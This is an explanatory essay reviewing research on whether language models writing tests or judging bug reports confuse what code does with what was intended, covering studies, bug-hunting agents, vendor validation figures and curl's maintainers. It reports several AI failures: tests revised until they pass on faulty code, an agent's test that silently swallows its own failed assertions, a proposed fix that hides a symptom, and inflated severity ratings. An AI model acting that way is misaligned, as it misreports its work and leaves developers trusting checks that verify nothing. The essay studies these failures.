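To measure how much models rely on names, Konstantinou and colleagues took 1,000 developer-written test cases from a collection of Java bugs from 2023 and made the names meaningless in two steps. They first renamed the tests, so that shouldThrowForExistingPath, meaning that the program should raise an error if a path already exists, became test0. They then also replaced variable names, changing path to var0, for example. Neither step changed what the tests did.

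GPT-4o-mini lost the most accuracy. With the fullest prompt, it fell from 62.5 percent to 58.2 percent without the test names and to 47.1 percent without the variable names as well, a loss of 15.4 points. The largest loss on any of the three prompts was 15.3 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, 10.2 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6.6 for Codestral.

The researchers describe the effect as models recognizing fewer correct assertions, so some of this loss may also come from the models' tendency to reject assertions. Codestral, the model most inclined to accept them, scored between 82 and 89 percent here, far above the others, as would be expected if most of the assertions were correct.

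The result matters for tools such as TOGA and TOGLL, which use a model to complete tests generated by EvoSuite. EvoSuite gives its tests names like test0, so the model lacks the clue it would get from the name of a test written by a developer.

Names can also mislead, because a programmer can change a function without renaming it, and a bad function can have a good name. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that model judges give too much credit for idiomatic names, tidy structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects they could find only by reasoning about what the code does when it runs.

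### Why passing on correct code proves little

In another part of the 2024 study, the models wrote their own assertions. With the fullest prompt, 62 to 77 percent of the assertions passed when the models wrote one per test. When they wrote five per test, at least one passed in 89 to 97 percent of cases.

The code in this part was always correct, so a model could write a passing assertion just by working out what the code returns. With faulty code, the same method would produce a passing assertion that records the fault. Because implemented and intended behavior are the same in correct code, a high pass rate can't show which of them the model was following.

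Konstantinou and colleagues then measured how many mutants the passing assertions detected. The scores were between 18 and 21 percent, slightly above those of EvoSuite's assertions in 11 of 12 comparisons. They acknowledge that a model can raise this score by writing more assertions. The comparison suggests that a model's assertions are at least as good as EvoSuite's at catching later changes to a correct program, but it doesn't show whether they would find a fault that was there from the start.

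### Tests written from faulty code

To find out whether a model takes code as proof of what was intended, one has to let it write tests from faulty code and then run them on both the faulty and the correct version. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this with 11 models from 2023 and 2024, on short Python problems from three public benchmarks. The models saw a description of the task, a correct solution, a faulty solution or some combination of these. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results. The last column shows how often correct tests found the fault in a faulty solution from a separate set.

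| What the model saw | Tests that passed on the correct solution | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72% | 41% |
| Description and correct code | 74% | 47% |
| Description and faulty code | 47% | 38% |
| Correct code only | 62% | 36% |
| Faulty code only | 47% | 23% |

Adding correct code to the description raised the share of correct tests by about two points, while adding faulty code lowered it by 25 points. Someone who doesn't know whether the code is correct therefore risks much more than they could gain by showing it to the model. Adding a description to faulty code did not raise the share of correct tests, but it raised the share of faults the tests found from 23 to 38 percent.

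The study also included 993 tasks from real Python projects. For most of them, the models produced no correct tests, whether they saw the correct code or the faulty code. On the 41 tasks where they did, tests written from the correct code found 13.5 percent of bugs, compared with 7.1 percent for tests written from the faulty code.

In *On the risk of coding before testing* (July 2026), Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis studied the now common practice of having one model write a program and then the tests for it. Five newer models, including GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each wrote ten solutions to every problem in three public collections. From the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, the researchers discarded any that failed more than half of the collection's own tests, then chose the one with the hardest fault for each problem. A model caught a fault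 if one of its tests failed on the faulty solution and passed on the correct one.

A model caught about 14 percent of the faults when it wrote its tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25 percent when it started a new conversation with only the task description. All five models did better without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

A separate comparison used fresh conversations throughout. Adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Once a model had the code, removing the description lowered detection by only another 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant for any model. Huang and colleagues had found a much larger benefit from descriptions. Their faults were easier to detect because they chose faulty solutions at random, and this may explain some of the difference.

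The follow-up also gives better evidence than the 2024 experiment that the code affects which results models write into their tests as correct. Tests written from the description alone caught the fault more often, even though they were often less likely to trigger it, that is, to make the faulty and correct programs behave differently. Tests written with the code in view triggered the fault but more often specified the wrong result. Neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they ran explained the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from descriptions alone and 7,789 with one of the other methods, and the smaller set caught more faults.

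Even with the code hidden, the models missed three-quarters of the faults. The researchers had deliberately chosen faults that were hard to catch. But each model was also testing for a mistake it had made itself, and hiding the code can't stop a model from misreading the description the same way twice.

### When a model sides with the original program

Models don't always defer to the code they see. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) took small public programs for which a model had already written a set of tests that all passed. They changed one line in each program, for example to make a loop run one time fewer, and asked the model to write tests for the changed version in a new conversation. The eight models included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

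Of 119,163 new tests, 23,977 failed on the changed program. More than 99 percent of these passed on the original program and ran the changed line. One program counted the distinct strings in its input, and the change made it ignore the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and an expected answer of 10, although the code in the prompt would return 9.

Haroon and colleagues treat this as a failure. They asked for tests that pass on the given code, and they suspect the models were repeating patterns from their training data. But if the changed line had been a bug, these 23,737 tests would have caught it. Whether the model was right depends on whether someone meant to change the program, and nothing in the prompt showed whether anyone did.

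About 80 percent of the tests passed on the changed program. Some of those must have checked for the new behavior, but others may not have tested it at all, so the study doesn't show how often the models took the code as correct. Its average pass rates don't show this either, because they fell to 79 percent even after edits that left the program's behavior unchanged, such as misleading variable names or comments.

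These programs were also solutions to well-known kinds of exercises, in which a single odd line stands out. The faulty solutions in the July study, by contrast, were plausible enough that the same model had written them. A model seems more likely to judge code wrong when something other than the code gives it a strong expectation of what the program should do, and it will rarely have such an expectation about the rules of a private project.

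### Faults that generated tests keep in place

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026), Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis studied the question in real projects. They used 145 pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers review before adding them to a project, from three widely used Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They inserted small faults into the changed code and kept those that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them, and it wrote a test that covered the change.

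They ran each test on the faulty version and on the original, and sorted it by the result.

| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault (fails on faulty code, passes on original) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforces the fault (passes on faulty code, fails on original) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

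The 2024 experiment lacked the decisive case, a test that enforces the fault because its wrong assertion agrees with the faulty code. In one SciPy example of this, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call with default values raised an error. The model wrote a test requiring that error.

However, these figures don't measure what the model believed. Following common practice, the researchers had the model revise each test until it passed on the faulty code, for up to six rounds. A test that revealed the fault was therefore treated as a failed attempt and was kept only if the model ran out of rounds. Charoosaei and colleagues acknowledge that this rule contributes to the gap and that they did not measure its effect separately.

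An ordinary tool would also discard every test that still failed at the end. Of the tests it would keep, 21 percent in SciPy, 11 percent in Qiskit and 29 percent in pandas require the faulty behavior. The code tested is known to contain a fault, so the share across a whole project would be much lower.

Tests that enforce a fault usually persist. The researchers carried 2,480 pairs of a fault and its enforcing test forward through later pull requests, for a median of four to nine months depending on the project. At the end, between 83 and 91 percent of the tests still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests caught the fault at some point for 36 percent of the pairs in SciPy, 8 percent in pandas, and 6 percent in Qiskit.

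When a developer fixes such a fault, the generated test will fail, as with any regression oracle. The developer may then mistake the test for a requirement that someone chose deliberately, even though no person decided on it.

The faults in this study were artificial, and some were unrealistically obvious. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model. The researchers suggest that a stronger one might detect more faults but might also more faithfully follow the instruction to make the test pass.

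### Hiding or discounting the code

The simplest remedy is to leave the code out of the prompt, and the July study found that this works even with poor descriptions. For one of its three collections, the study used task descriptions that other researchers had deliberately made vaguer or less complete. Tests written from these descriptions alone still caught 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written from the original descriptions and the code. But the problems have been public for years, and a badly documented feature in a company's own software would be a harder case.

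Prompting the models to be more careful did not solve the problem. In the 2024 study, Konstantinou and colleagues warned GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy and, separately, had it summarize the code before judging. Neither changed the basic pattern. In the July study, Konstantinou and colleagues tried summaries, step-by-step reasoning and a round of self-checking on all five models. With each method, the share of faults caught was still 13 to 16 points lower when the models saw the code than with the description alone.

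Documents can take the place of the code, but their quality matters. Ma and Eisty describe AugmenTest, which uses documentation and developers' comments instead of source code. On 142 Java classes, it produced correct oracles up to 30 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for TOGA. The 2024 study also cites work in which developers' documentation raised accuracy by up to 20 percent and documentation generated by a language model raised it by about 10 percent. A model that writes documentation from faulty code can copy the fault into it, so generated documentation is a poor way to check that code.

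Ma and Eisty's own experiment, in which models were given a requirement but no code, is only a weak test of this remedy. The researchers' reference answers agreed with the program on 95.8 percent of tests, so following the requirement and matching the program would rarely have led to different answers.

In *From Implemented to Expected Behaviors*, Ruberto, Perera and colleagues proposed a way to use recorded behavior without assuming it is correct. Their method, LLMProphet, starts with tests from a tool such as EvoSuite. For each test, it prompts a model to judge whether the assertion would hold in a correct program. The prompt includes the names and inputs of the program's functions, but not the code inside them. It also includes the remaining tests as examples, with a warning that some may be wrong.

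In one paper's example, a customer of a flight-booking program prefers to fly on May 20 and can accept four days either way, but the program returns May 15. EvoSuite would record May 15 as the expected answer. A model can infer from the input name flexibilityDays that the date should fall between May 16 and May 24.

Ruberto and colleagues tested GPT-4o on this one example, varying the number of correct and faulty tests in the prompt. It rejected the wrong date in all ten trials and accepted a correct date in nine of ten. The one mistake came when the prompt contained five example tests, all faulty. But GPT-4o also gave the right answers with no example tests, so the method's distinctive cross-checking made no measurable difference here. The names and general knowledge about booking flights were enough. The researchers did not compare the method with showing GPT-4o the code, and they say this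 comparison is still needed.

Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that when a generated test fails, tools could report the failure to a developer as a possible fault instead of revising or discarding the test. Of the tests in their study that still failed after six rounds, 14 percent in SciPy and 11 percent in both Qiskit and pandas revealed the inserted fault. The rest also failed on the original code. A developer who checked every failure would therefore investigate roughly seven to nine tests for each fault found. In a pull request with no fault, every failure would be a false alarm.

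## Agents that search for bugs and decide which are real

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had planted or selected the faults, so they knew which verdicts were right. Since 2025, researchers and companies have sent agents to look for bugs in working software, where the right verdicts aren't known in advance. An agent is a language model that can read files, run programs and act on what it finds over many steps. It can investigate a failed test, and it files a report only if it concludes that the behavior is a bug. The software's maintainers can then say whether they agree.

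### Testing a rule on many inputs

Most tests check specific examples, such as whether a sorting function turns [1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. In property-based testing, the developer instead states a rule that should hold for every input of a certain kind, such as "no number in the result is smaller than the one before it". A program then generates many inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. Hypothesis does this for Python and reports the simplest failing input it can find.

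Many useful rules don't require anyone to know the right answer. Decoding an encoded message should return the original message. The sine of π − *x* should equal the sine of *x*, whatever that value is. A fast version of a function should agree with a slow one.

But Hypothesis can't supply the rule, and a bad rule produces bad verdicts no matter how many inputs are tested. The sorting rule above, like the `count` check for remove_duplicates, would accept a function that always returned an empty list. A rule can also require something nobody intended. Developers use property-based testing less than example-based tests because they find it hard to think of rules worth testing. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to come up with the rules.

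### An agent in six steps

The agent is a set of written instructions for Claude Code. In the main experiment, it ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025.

The agent first determines whether its target is a file, a function or a module (a group of related functions). It then reads the target's documentation and source code, along with code that calls it. Next, it proposes rules. Its instructions allow only rules with strong support in a docstring, a comment or the way other code uses the function, not rules the agent merely thinks are true. It then turns a few of the best rules into Hypothesis tests, limited to inputs the function should accept.

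The agent decides what was intended mainly in the fifth step. It runs the tests and, for each failure, asks whether it can reproduce the failure with a short script, whether the input is realistic and the documentation or other code guarantees the behavior the test requires, and whether the problem would affect real users. If the failure looks like a false alarm, the agent revises the test. It also has to check that passing tests are meaningful. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* describes one run in which the agent noticed that it had wrapped a whole test in code that ignored errors. Once it removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a bug.

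The sixth step is to write a report containing the failing input, a script that reproduces the problem, an argument that the behavior is wrong and, where possible, a proposed fix.

This design shows the model the code, and seeing the code lowered the share of faults caught in the July 2026 study by Konstantinou and colleagues. Requiring evidence is meant to counteract that, since a docstring can contradict the code. Maaz and colleagues did not test the agent without access to the code, so nobody knows how well this requirement works.

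### About half of the reports were right

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 933 modules in 100 Python packages. They chose 30 of the packages themselves and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent wrote 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each, and found something to report in 84 percent of the modules.

Opus 4.1 then scored every report, and the researchers drew 50 at random from the top 80 percent. Two researchers independently judged whether each report described a valid bug and, if so, whether they would send it to the maintainers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was low (kappa = 0.31). If each had called 56 percent of the reports valid, that kappa would mean they agreed on about two reports in three. After discussing their differences, they judged 56 percent of the reports to be valid bugs and 32 percent to be both valid and worth reporting.

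The false discovery rate was therefore 44 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 30 to 58 percent. That interval accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't account for the lowest-scoring fifth of the reports, which the sample excluded and which probably contained more false alarms, or for uncertainty about the verdicts. The two reviewers were not the packages' maintainers, and their kappa was well below that of the people who sorted Brave's bug reports.

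The researchers used what they had learned to write a stricter scoring guide with a maximum of 15 points, and Opus 4.1 applied it to all 984 reports. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting. Because the sample is so small, the true share of valid reports at that score could be from about 65 to 95 percent. This is still a clear improvement, similar to what Engler and colleagues achieved by ranking rule violations.

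That precision comes with low recall. If 56 percent of all 984 reports were valid, they would include about 550 valid bugs. A developer who read only the top 21 reports would see 18 of those bugs.

In a second phase, the researchers ran the agent with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on ten important packages and paid three experts to check the most serious findings. The checks took an average of one hour per bug, so verifying a report can cost far more than the few dollars it costs to write. The researchers dropped any bug that at least one expert was unsure about, then reviewed the rest again themselves before reporting anything.

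### Three names and what they promised

Maaz and colleagues, who call package maintainers "the ultimate arbiter of truth", sent them five of the first reports. Three led to accepted fixes, including one for a missing parenthesis in a color code. The researchers submitted a patch for the fourth, and maintainers rejected the fifth because the behavior was intended. The researchers chose these five because they were interesting, so the results don't show how often the agent is right.

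The agent's best-known success was finding a bug in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work. The function `numpy.random.wald` draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which are positive by definition. The agent tried very large means, starting at 100 million, and got some negative results. The cause was catastrophic cancellation, in which rounding errors can swamp the small difference between two large, nearly equal numbers. The researchers rewrote the calculation, reducing its relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude, and NumPy's maintainers accepted the change.

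The agent correctly identified the behavior as unintended, but its proposed fix was wrong. It suggested replacing negative numbers with zero or drawing again, which would have hidden the symptom and left the faulty calculation in place.

The rejected report was about dateutil, a library for working with dates. Its `easter` function can calculate Easter by three methods. The agent tested whether the answer was always a Sunday in March or April. For the year 2480, the Julian method gave April 19, a Friday according to Python, and the Orthodox method gave May 5. The agent reported both as errors.

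April 19, 2480 in the Julian calendar is the same day as May 5, 2480 in the Gregorian calendar, and it is a Sunday. The calendars will be 16 days apart by then because the Julian calendar keeps the leap days that the Gregorian calendar skips in most century years. Python gave the weekday as Friday because its date type treats April 19 as a Gregorian date. Orthodox Easter regularly falls in May, as it did in 2024. The maintainers replied that the behavior was intended but acknowledged that it was confusing.

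The test printed in the agent's report would pass for any date, because it ignores every error that occurs inside it, including its own failed assertions. The agent had noticed and corrected this same flaw in another run. The suspicious dates appeared in a separate script.

A third report was about LookupDict, a class in the requests library, which Python programs use to fetch web pages. The class builds on Python's built-in dictionary type and has "Dict" in its name, so the agent tested whether it behaved like a dictionary. It didn't, but someone had raised the same complaint on GitHub in 2022, and a maintainer had answered that the class was never meant to behave like one.

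The agent relied on a name in all three cases. NumPy's documentation says that the function draws numbers from the Wald distribution, and the agent added from its own knowledge that these numbers are positive. This was safe because mathematicians define the distribution and NumPy's developers had no reason to want a different one. But the developers of requests could decide what "Dict" meant in LookupDict. "Easter" is an intermediate case, because churches define the date but dateutil's developers chose which calendar to write it in.

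Maaz and colleagues list "intent ambiguity" as a limitation and say that the agent cannot tell a deliberate departure from a bug. For LookupDict, that overstates the difficulty. The maintainer's answer had been public for three years and the agent had internet access, so a search of the project's past issues could have settled the question before the agent wrote its report.

### What the agent misses

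None of these figures shows how many bugs the agent missed, because nobody knows how many the 100 packages contain. *PBT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use property-based testing, measures missed bugs directly. Its main score is recall, the share of bugs an agent finds, over three runs. To do well, an agent has to turn rules in a library's documentation into Hypothesis tests and choose inputs that reveal violations. A secondary score, full recall, distinguishes agents that find one bug per problem from those that test the documented rules thoroughly.

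The benchmark uses two prompts. The open-ended one instructs the agent to understand the library, look for behavior that existing tests don't cover and write a failing test. The other instructs it to use Hypothesis and explains three kinds of rule: round trips such as encoding and decoding, comparison with a model implementation, and invariants. With the open-ended prompt, no agent installed or imported Hypothesis in any run, and all of them wrote ordinary example-based tests. The approach of Maaz and colleagues therefore seems to depend on telling the agent to use Hypothesis.

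The benchmark's creators advise against ranking agents by the gap between the two prompts, because the gap reflects both the benefit of property-based testing and how much effort an agent puts into an open-ended request.

The documentation states the rules, so the benchmark provides little evidence about cases like LookupDict, where the agent had to work out which rule the developers wanted. Recall also doesn't account for false alarms.

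### Memory errors and logic bugs

Agents have a nearly perfect way to confirm one kind of bug, memory errors. Programs in languages such as C can read or write memory that they shouldn't touch, and a tool called AddressSanitizer adds checks to the program that catch this as it happens. If an agent supplies an input that triggers one of these checks, the error is real, whatever the agent believed about the program's purpose. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 112 such bugs in the Firefox browser, all of which proved to be real.

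Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that their near-perfect way of checking the model's reports does not work for logic bugs. They define these bugs as gaps between what code does and what its specification or security model requires. A program with a logic bug may never crash or touch the wrong memory. For example, if a website lets a stranger open someone else's account, every instruction may run exactly as written.

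They then make the strong claim that Claude Mythos Preview, the model they were introducing in April 2026, can "reliably distinguish" the intended behavior of code from its implemented behavior. For example, they say the model recognizes that a login function should admit only authorized users, even if the code contains a way around the check. They also say that the model found many logic bugs, including ways to log in without a password.

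The example shows that the model did not take code as proof of what was intended, since it would then have treated the way around the check as part of the design. But a login function, like the Wald distribution, has much the same purpose in every program, so a model can infer that purpose from general knowledge. It needs more than that to decide whether guests on a particular site may read old invoices, or whether an administrator's assistant may reset passwords. Anthropic's report gives no error rate for either kind of case to support the word "reliably".

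The report also compares the model's severity ratings with those of human experts. The experts reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89 percent of cases. In 98 percent, the two ratings were at most one level apart. These figures measure agreement about how much harm a flaw could do, not whether anyone intended the behavior. A reviewer can agree that a flaw would be serious without having asked the developers about it.

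The reports were also a poor sample for this purpose, because Anthropic's researchers had concentrated on memory errors and sent reviewers the findings they considered most severe. If 20 of the 198 reports had concerned logic bugs and the model had been wrong about all 20, it could still have scored 89 percent by matching the reviewers on 176 of the other 178. The reviewers also never saw behavior that the model had wrongly accepted as intended, because the model wrote no report about it. The 89 percent is raw agreement, not corrected for chance with a statistic such as kappa.

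### Later validation figures

Anthropic has since published larger checks of its models' findings. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on its effort to secure widely used software, covers 1,752 assessed findings that the model had rated high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, found that 90.6 percent were valid, but only 62.4 percent were both valid and high or critical in severity. By November 2, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2 percent, according to the public dashboard of Anthropic (2026).

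These are good results for bug reports of any origin, and far better than the Python agent's 56 percent, but they measure something different. The firms reproduce a problem and decide whether it is a real bug. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if the maintainer won't fix it, for example because the problem lies outside the threats the project tries to defend against. By that standard, a report that Excel accepts February 29, 1900 as a date could count as a true positive. Anthropic says it relies on the firms because it learns a maintainer's view only after sending the report, and it warns that the firms may sometimes be wrong.

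The dashboard gives no separate rate for logic bugs. Roughly two-thirds of the findings with published entries in the international vulnerability catalog are labeled as memory errors, which are the easiest to confirm. The overall rate could therefore be high even if the rate for logic bugs were much lower.

A patch is better evidence about intent, because it means someone responsible for the software wanted the behavior changed. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings (12 percent) by November 2. Many of the rest were waiting in a queue, so the unpatched findings can't be counted as rejections.

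In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same published findings. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Claude's ratings had agreed closely with those of hired reviewers in April, so the gap with maintainers suggests that people who know how a program is used judge its flaws differently.

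His other objection is weaker. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he asks how the true positive rate could have risen while far more findings turned out to be duplicates, or were withdrawn, than were fixed. But a duplicate is still a real bug, and Anthropic's definition counts it as one. A withdrawal may mean only that someone else had already reported the problem, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

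### What curl's maintainers found

The most detailed account by someone who receives bug reports from these agents is from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet. Curl runs on billions of devices, and its code has been checked unusually thoroughly. It is also a good place to look for logic bugs. Stenberg notes on his blog that only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities the project had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November came from mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented.

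*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a scan of 178,000 lines of code with Mythos Preview in May. The scan produced five findings labeled "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), published in November, covers 45 more claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up for it. The table shows what curl's maintainers decided.

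| Maintainers' verdict | Mythos scan, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

All three non-bugs in May were shortcomings that the model reported as faults even though curl's documentation already described them to programmers who use the library. The scan covered two directories of source code, so the model may not have read that documentation. It did better with problems that it didn't present as security flaws. The same scan listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with "barely any false positives".

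In the November results, 11 percent of the claims were right about a vulnerability, but 41 of 45, or 91 percent, were right that something in the code needed fixing. The second figure comes closer to measuring whether a model can tell implemented from intended behavior, and it is impressive for such a heavily tested program. However, it comes from one project, and Anthropic doesn't say which model the service uses.

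One of the four wrong reports described curl's correct behavior as a flaw and recommended replacing it with an inferior method, which would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. A maintainer caught the mistake, but an agent allowed to apply its own patches might have made curl less safe and recorded the change as a successful repair.

The low rate for vulnerabilities is partly due to a change in curl's standard. Its maintainers had recently decided to stop treating very unlikely problems as vulnerabilities, so they might have accepted some of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities a year earlier. They had changed their view of what the program should protect against, even though its behavior was the same. A model that learned the old standard would get these cases wrong until someone told it about the new one. In the slides for his October talk *High volume AI vulnerability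 reports* (2026), Stenberg describes AI as great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context".

He does not oppose these tools, and in *ignore the slop* (2026) he objects to calling AI-assisted reports "slop" because they are now typically accurate, though much too long. He complains that the November reports too readily classified bugs as vulnerabilities and often described theoretical problems that no user had run into.

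A model's failure to find bugs is not good evidence that a program behaves as intended, either. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool listed nothing. Within days, a system from the company AISLE found six more vulnerabilities that received entries in the international catalog, as its researcher Stanislav Fort recounts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026). AISLE sells that system and had a strong incentive to publicize the contrast, but the six vulnerabilities show that the earlier scans had missed some.

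### What a working demonstration proves

Companies that receive many AI-written bug reports have begun to require proof. GitHub wants each report to include a tested demonstration of the problem, according to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop*. In the same article, Cloudflare's security chief, Grant Bourzikas, says that AI tools tend to give users what they ask for, so when asked to find flaws, they report speculative ones that people have to rule out. Mythos raised fewer false alarms when Cloudflare tried it on 50 of its own code repositories, and Bourzikas singles out the model's ability to write its own demonstrations.

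A demonstration is enough to confirm a memory error, but for a logic bug it shows only that the program does what the report describes. The maintainer also needs to know whether that behavior was intended. The agent's script for dateutil correctly displayed the two dates for Easter, and the documented shortcomings in curl were real behavior. More testing could not have shown that these reports were wrong, but reading the right document or asking a maintainer could have.

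### Visual faults in video games

Video game testers have to judge whether behavior was intended from images instead of code. They watch for glitches, such as a character who sinks into the floor or a car that hovers above the road. A model that sees only an image has to rely on its general knowledge of how worlds behave, but games break the rules of the real world on purpose. A hovering car is a fault in a realistic racing game but may be intended in one set in the future.

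GPT-4o detected glitches in images with 82.9 percent accuracy on VideoGameQA-Bench, a public benchmark by Taesiri and colleagues. *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a test of the same model, with the same prompt, on 100 images from real game development. The model's accuracy fell to 46 percent, with an F1 of 0.52. These scores imply that it correctly identified about 29 images with a glitch and 17 without one, and was wrong about the other 54.

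The drop may come more from missed faults than from misjudged intentions. The researchers point out that faults in real development are often subtle and hard to spot during normal play, so GPT-4o, a model from 2024, may have failed to detect many of them. Newer models may detect more, but detecting that a car hovers does not show whether the designer wanted it to.

The researchers got much better results on a different task. Given a written description of a bug and a video, their system picked out a frame showing the bug 89 percent of the time. But a person had already decided that the behavior was a bug and described it.

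False alarms would also add up. *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection* (2026) covers 19,738 frames from 41 hours of play. If nearly all the frames in a collection of that size were normal and a judge wrongly flagged one normal frame in twenty, testers would have to review almost a thousand false alarms.

Another approach is to give the model a reference to compare the image with, as the glitch-detection benchmark *RefGlitch-Bench* (2026) does. The model can then use evidence of how this car should look in this game instead of general knowledge of how cars behave. However, a reference from an earlier version of the game may contain the same fault.

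## When no record settles what was intended

An agent could have settled some of the disputes so far by looking up the answer, as with LookupDict in requests. In other cases nobody wrote the answer down, and everything a judge can read fits more than one intention. A better model is more likely to find a subtle memory error in the code, but it would still have no record of what was intended.

### Two intentions behind the same code

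Suppose a shop's program has a function with the docstring "Sort the orders by date". The function's tests use only orders with different dates. Ana and Ben both placed orders on May 3, Ana first, and the function lists Ana before Ben. A developer then switches to a faster sorting method, and the function now lists Ben first.

Whether this is a bug depends on what the original programmer wanted. She may have wanted orders with the same date to stay in the order they arrived, a property called stability, or she may have cared only about the dates. Python's built-in sort is stable, so she could have written the same code, docstring and tests with either intention. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show how a test can be too strict. If nobody required stability, a test that expects a particular order of equal items may reject a correct program.

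Bayes' rule shows why more skill at reading the evidence doesn't help here:

P(stable | evidence) / P(dates only | evidence) = [P(evidence | stable) / P(evidence | dates only)] × [P(stable) / P(dates only)]

If the programmer was equally likely to produce this evidence with either intention, the fraction in the first brackets is 1, so the odds are the same as before anyone read the code. If 70 percent of programmers who write such functions want stability, a judge can do no better than answer "stable" every time and be wrong in 30 percent of cases.

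Exact ties like this are probably rare. For example, the program might also print a packing list that makes sense only if earlier orders come first, and a better model is more likely to find that list and understand what it implies. So better models should get more of these cases right, as far as the evidence allows. For the same reason, a judge should search carefully before concluding that no record exists.

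Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes the same limit for specifications, arguing that only the user can say whether one is correct.

### Why the record is missing

The programmer may have wanted stability and told nobody. In that case there is a correct answer, and she can give it if she can be reached and still remembers.

Or she may never have thought about two orders on the same day. Then she had no intention for anyone to discover, and if someone asks her now, she will be making a new decision. We could loosely call whatever she would have said at the time her intention, but her answer might have depended on the question. If asked whether a list with Ana first looked right, she might have said yes, and she might have said the same about a list with Ben first.

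Sometimes there is plenty of evidence, but it conflicts. The warehouse manager wants first come, first served, while the developer responsible for speed wants to be free to change the sorting method. More documents won't help unless one of them establishes whose wishes count. The same difficulty arose with February 29, 1900 in Excel.

Intentions can also change after the program is in use, because users come to rely on accidental behavior. Software engineers know this as Hyrum's law, named after Hyrum Wright, which holds that once a program has enough users, every behavior they can observe will have somebody depending on it, regardless of what is documented.

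A real example is std::sort, the standard C++ sort function, which has never guaranteed the order of equal items. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022) describes how engineers replaced the algorithm behind it in a widely used version of the C++ library. Many users' tests compared a program's output with a saved copy of earlier output and depended on the old order. A failed test showed that the order had changed, but not whether the user wanted the old order or had merely recorded it. The engineers found the migration almost impossible to automate because they couldn't tell which changes users would accept.

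Writing the intention down doesn't always prevent this. Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93* describes a Google hash function, which turns data into short numbers for fast lookup. The code included a comment that the hashing method could change, but other code came to depend on the existing results, including live systems that used them to label stored data. This held back improvements to the function, and the maintainers could no longer decide what to do from the original intention alone.

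The C++ engineers added a debugging mode that shuffles items before sorting them, so that code that depends on the order of equal items fails early. For a similar problem with hash tables, *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* recommends either making the order random or promising a particular one. Either choice also makes clear to anyone who later has to judge the behavior whether the order matters.

### How far shared conventions go

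One reply is that people leave most things unsaid and still understand one another because they share conventions. Nobody needs to write that a sorting function must return the same items it received. If the shop's function dropped half the orders, everyone would call that a bug. Conventions can also help with equal items. C++ has a separate function, std::stable_sort, that keeps equal items in their original order, so choosing std::sort is some evidence that the programmer didn't care about keeping that order.

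This reply is right about many cases, and it explains how models can find real bugs in undocumented code. But conventions differ. For example, Python's sort is guaranteed to be stable and C++'s ordinary sort isn't, so a programmer who moves from Python to C++ may expect stability without knowing that it requires a different function.

A convention also shows only what people usually want. If 95 percent of programmers follow it, a judge that relies on it will be wrong about the other 5 percent, including everyone who deliberately departed from it. And if the programmer never thought about equal dates, following the convention may be sensible, but someone responsible for the program still has to decide to do so.

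### Hidden requirements in SWE-bench

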